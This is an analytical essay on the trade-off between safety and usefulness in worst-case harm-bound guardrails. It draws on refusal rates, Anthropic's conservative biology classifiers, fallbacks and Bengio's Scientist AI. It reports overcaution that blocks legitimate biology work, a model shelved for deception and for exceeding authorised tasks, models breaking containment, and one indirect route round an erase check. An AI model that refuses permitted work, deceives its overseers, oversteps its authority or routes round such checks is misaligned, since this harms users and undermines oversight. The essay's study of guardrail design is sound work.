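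The delays matter more for agents than for conversations. With step-by-step reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took almost eight seconds to check a harmless request, while the fastest commercial service took about a twentieth of a second. An agent that needs approval for 1,000 steps in a row would wait more than two hours with Claude and less than a minute with the fastest service. That service belongs to Enkrypt AI, which employs all of the researchers, so an independent comparison would be useful. A worst-case guardrail that had to search for the most alarming theory before every step could be slower than any of these.

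A better guardrail can let less harm through and also be more useful, although Kumar and colleagues conclude that reducing harm necessarily reduces usefulness. Anthropic's latest classifiers are harder to bypass than its first ones, according to the company's own tests, and they also refuse fewer harmless queries. The trade-off does apply to a designer who can only adjust the strictness of an existing tool.

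Current models also differ greatly in how many harmless requests they refuse for a given level of caution. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how often three Claude models refused to screen biological sequences for hazards.

| Model | Toxins refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

The confidence intervals for Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 overlap for toxins but are far apart for harmless sequences. Sonnet 5 refused almost six times as many harmless sequences as Opus 4.8, yet was little or no more cautious about toxins. When a model refused in this test, it did no screening, so overcaution could make the check less useful for safety.

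Anthropic deliberately accepted a very high rate of false blocks when it launched Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable models of 2026. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the classifiers at first blocked almost all biology queries and sent them to a less capable model. The company knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that refining the classifiers first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August it retrained the classifiers, which cut diverted biology queries by about 85 per cent in its tests. They still divert questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remains unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

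In the company's own example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A guardrail that diverts toxicology questions could delay the next drug of this kind without patients ever knowing.

So the premise about lost work is false for most users of today's guardrails but true for some professionals. A worst-case bound would probably be worse for both groups. Developers tune a classifier to limit both missed harms and false alarms, and they can retrain it when users complain, as Anthropic did. If they made a worst-case rule ignore a theory that still fits the data, they would lose the guarantee in the case where that theory is true.

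### What do buyers compare?

The restrictions on Fable 5 hardly affected its overall scores, so they probably gave buyers who cared only about performance little reason to reject it. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed about 8 per cent of the tasks in the company's index to the older Opus 4.8 but still came first, 3.5 per cent ahead of that model. Vals AI, another testing company, scored Fable 5 both with and without the older model's answers.

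| Test | With the older model's answers | With refusals counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Overall Vals Index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

On the science questions, counting refusals as failures moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. A chemistry department would therefore find 93 models ranked above it, while a law firm comparing overall scores would see a difference of about a fifth of a point. If both choose by performance, the law firm may still buy the cautious system.

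Developers have less room for caution when rivals are close and tasks are long. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results, safeguards affected about 35 per cent of Fable 5's tasks. The pass rate was 22.8 per cent on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6 per cent on those where Opus 4.8 took over. The two groups of tasks differed, so the safeguards may not explain the whole gap. The combined result was 22.0 per cent, behind 24.0 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was also slightly ahead on the unaffected tasks. Even so, a developer two points behind a competitor has a strong reason to look for and remove blocks on harmless requests.

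Users lose much less value from a block when the system gives a substitute answer, or *fallback*. The loss is the share of tasks blocked multiplied by the share of their value that the substitute fails to provide. If a guardrail blocks 8 per cent of tasks and the substitute is 80 per cent as good, users lose 1.6 per cent of the value instead of 8. Fallbacks are now a normal part of Anthropic's releases. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes their use for a narrow set of requests to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

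Some proposed harm guardrails include a fallback for when they block an action or output. In their Scientist AI paper, Bengio and colleagues suggest that a rejected action could go to a simpler AI that is guaranteed to stay within narrower bounds. In their 2026 design, withholding an output can trigger a safe fallback policy.

Whether falling back to an older model works depends on why the action is dangerous. An older model is a safer substitute in biology because it has less expertise to offer a malicious user. But if a company's guardrail blocks the deletion of a file because a plausible theory predicts the loss of a contract, having a weaker model delete the same file would be no safer. The fallback would have to be a different action, such as archiving the file. In research, where people want the system to try something new, there may be no safer action to substitute.

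Restricted access also reduces the loss of usefulness. Anthropic runs a verification programme that gives life scientists access to models with more permissive biology safeguards. This helps the people whom false blocks hurt most, and it makes sense against misuse because verified users are less likely to be malicious. It does much less about a system's own mistakes, which harm bounds are also supposed to prevent. For example, a system could still erase a contract during a clean-up requested by a verified administrator.

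Developers do not choose purely by performance. Anthropic's *Classifier Fallback & Billing* describes Fable 5's safeguards as "deliberately conservative" and tuned first for robustness. Accepting false blocks at launch allowed Anthropic to sell the product in other fields. A harm bound could win customers in the same way. If a hospital would otherwise ban an AI agent from ordering drugs, an agent whose guardrail blocks 30 per cent of orders may be much better than none.

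The later history of Fable 5 is less encouraging for very cautious designs. Anthropic spent the weeks after launch working to remove false blocks and has promised to continue.

### Can one method be safe enough and useful enough?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a related doubt about Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent. He was not convinced that a method that uses no knowledge of what people value could be both safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and useful enough to replace other AI techniques. An agent pessimistic enough to inspire confidence might hand every decision to its mentor. Shah still thought the work valuable, and he agreed that much of the danger would disappear if AI systems avoided drastic actions in unfamiliar situations.

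Cohen and Hutter's theorem partly supports Shah's objection, since it prevents unprecedented successes as readily as unprecedented disasters. A harm bound is less vulnerable to the objection because it uses data about which outcomes are harmful. Still, the trial counts suggest that if every novel action in every field has to satisfy the bound, the system will be very slow to do anything new.

The easiest way to answer Shah's objection is to avoid relying on one method for every action. Suppose a guardrail applies the worst-case bound only to the 2 per cent of actions that could do irreversible harm, and blocks 30 per cent of those. It then blocks 0.6 per cent of all actions, which is a trivial loss if all actions are equally valuable. But if the checked actions are worth 50 times as much as the others on average, they account for about half of the total value, and the guardrail loses about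 15 per cent of it. This might well be the case for a system that prepares a thousand routine documents and proposes one new drug.

Selective use also reduces the caution needed, because the company can divide its permitted risk among fewer actions. If only 20,000 of its million actions can erase anything, the number of harmless trials required falls from about a billion to 20 million.

The guarantee then depends on how the system selects actions for checking. The company could check every command that erases data and deny the system permission to erase anything in other ways. This rule is simple to enforce but can miss indirect routes. For example, the system might move a contract into a folder that the server empties every night. A trained classifier might notice this, but if it misses one dangerous action in 100, the bound won't be applied to that action.

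Anthropic's two-stage arrangement offers a partial solution. The company could use a first check that needs little compute and flags anything remotely suspicious, then apply the worst-case bound only to the flagged actions. But false alarms would be a bigger problem than they are at Anthropic, where the second check is better at recognising harmless requests. A worst-case bound might block many of the harmless actions it received. The first check would therefore have to be fairly accurate, and the guarantee would still not cover harmful actions it missed.

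Confining the bound to a narrow field can also make it more useful. Bengio and colleagues propose guardrails for specialised systems, such as those for medical diagnosis or driving, and point out that most scientific research stays within one domain. A guardrail for a narrow field needs fewer theories, and people may already agree on what counts as harm there. A hospital system that only adjusts doses of familiar painkillers would have plenty of records to learn from, and when the guardrail blocked one drug, a doctor could often prescribe another.

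A narrow system can still be dangerous, because its smaller set of theories may omit the true one. A dosing system that considers only patients' reactions to drugs has no theory in which a faulty pump delivers ten times the displayed dose. Even a perfect bound for painkillers would also not address the largest problem, the risks from agents that can do almost anything a person can. Bengio and colleagues write that the leading companies are increasingly trying to build such agents, and they proposed Scientist AI largely because of those risks.

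I therefore think Shah's doubt is a strong objection to replacing general-purpose AI with a pessimistic system, but a much weaker one to using a harm bound inside a larger system. For example, a hospital could let ordinary AI draft its letters and use a worst-case guardrail for drug orders. This would protect the hospital where it most needs protection, but the guarantee would not cover everything its AI does.

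### What could make up for the lost work?

Even a selective bound costs money, and a competitor may do without it. Suppose the file company's guardrail blocks 10,000 clean-ups, one of which would have destroyed a customer's only copy of a design. Staff handle the blocked clean-ups by hand at £5 each, or £50,000 in total. Losing the design would have cost the customer £1 million. The guardrail is worth having, but if the contract limits the company's liability to £20,000, the company saves money by switching it off. Full liability would make it cheaper to keep the guardrail on, even if its accuracy stayed the same.

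Law can also impose the same loss of usefulness on every competitor. Airliner makers can accept very strict reliability requirements partly because their rivals have to meet them too. AI law is far from imposing such requirements. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the European Union has moved its duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. New York's RAISE Act, which covers the most advanced models, takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026). Neither law requires a worst-case bound, and developers will probably try to comply by using classifiers and tests, which block less than such a bound would.

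Voluntary restraint has proved fragile under competition. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to what the sceptic predicts, since even a company that cares about safety and often says so would not promise to fall behind.

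OpenAI's decision in September to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra points the other way. It had planned to release the model in October, but internal tests showed more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model and a tendency to go beyond authorised tasks. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment. OpenAI had intended the model for ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, so it gave up a commercially valuable release.

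It is hard to know how far this decision generalises. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* describes it as a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. The decision followed a summer in which OpenAI's models had broken out of containment and breached another company's platform, so another incident could have been very damaging. A model that misreports its own work is also a worse product, and OpenAI still had the previous model to offer.

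More importantly, OpenAI had seen GPT-6.1 Astra misbehave. A guardrail based on a worst-case bound often blocks an action that nobody has seen go wrong, because one theory that hasn't been ruled out predicts that it might. Executives who will withdraw a model after a failed test may not accept thousands of blocked actions on those grounds. Their customers would notice the lost work every day and might never know if the guardrail had prevented an accident.

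Public money can support a cautious design before anyone wants to buy it. In September 2026 Canada and Germany announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars for LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI. TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* gives Canada's share as 150 million Canadian dollars and Germany's as 100 million euros. The money will pay for researchers, computing and an office in Berlin, according to LawZero (2026). LawZero announced in July that the chip maker NVIDIA had also donated computing.

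The ministers who announced the funding spoke of good jobs and national control over technology as well as safety. A government might accept a somewhat less capable system for the sake of jobs or national control, which a private buyer would have no reason to consider. BetaKit reports that LawZero chose to be a non-profit to insulate itself from market and government pressures. Taking this much money from two governments may make government pressure harder to avoid, but it frees LawZero from having to sell a finished product soon.

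LawZero's funding does not oblige anyone to use Scientist AI. LawZero intends the system to work first as a guardrail for other companies' systems, including Claude and Google's Gemini, and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The intended users include organisations that deploy AI as well as the companies that build it. That could help adoption, since a poisoned patient affects a hospital more directly than the developer of its AI. But the hospital will also notice every delayed prescription, which could discourage it from using the guardrail.

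Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that a useful version needs competitive predictive performance as well as safety, and that their safety argument does not establish competitive performance. The guardrail they outline uses an average, so it should block less than a worst-case rule with a cut-off low enough for the guarantee to hold. Hospitals and companies might therefore accept this guardrail but still reject the stricter rule. If they reject even this guardrail as too cautious, the stricter rule will have little chance outside the few jobs where a single mistake is intolerable.
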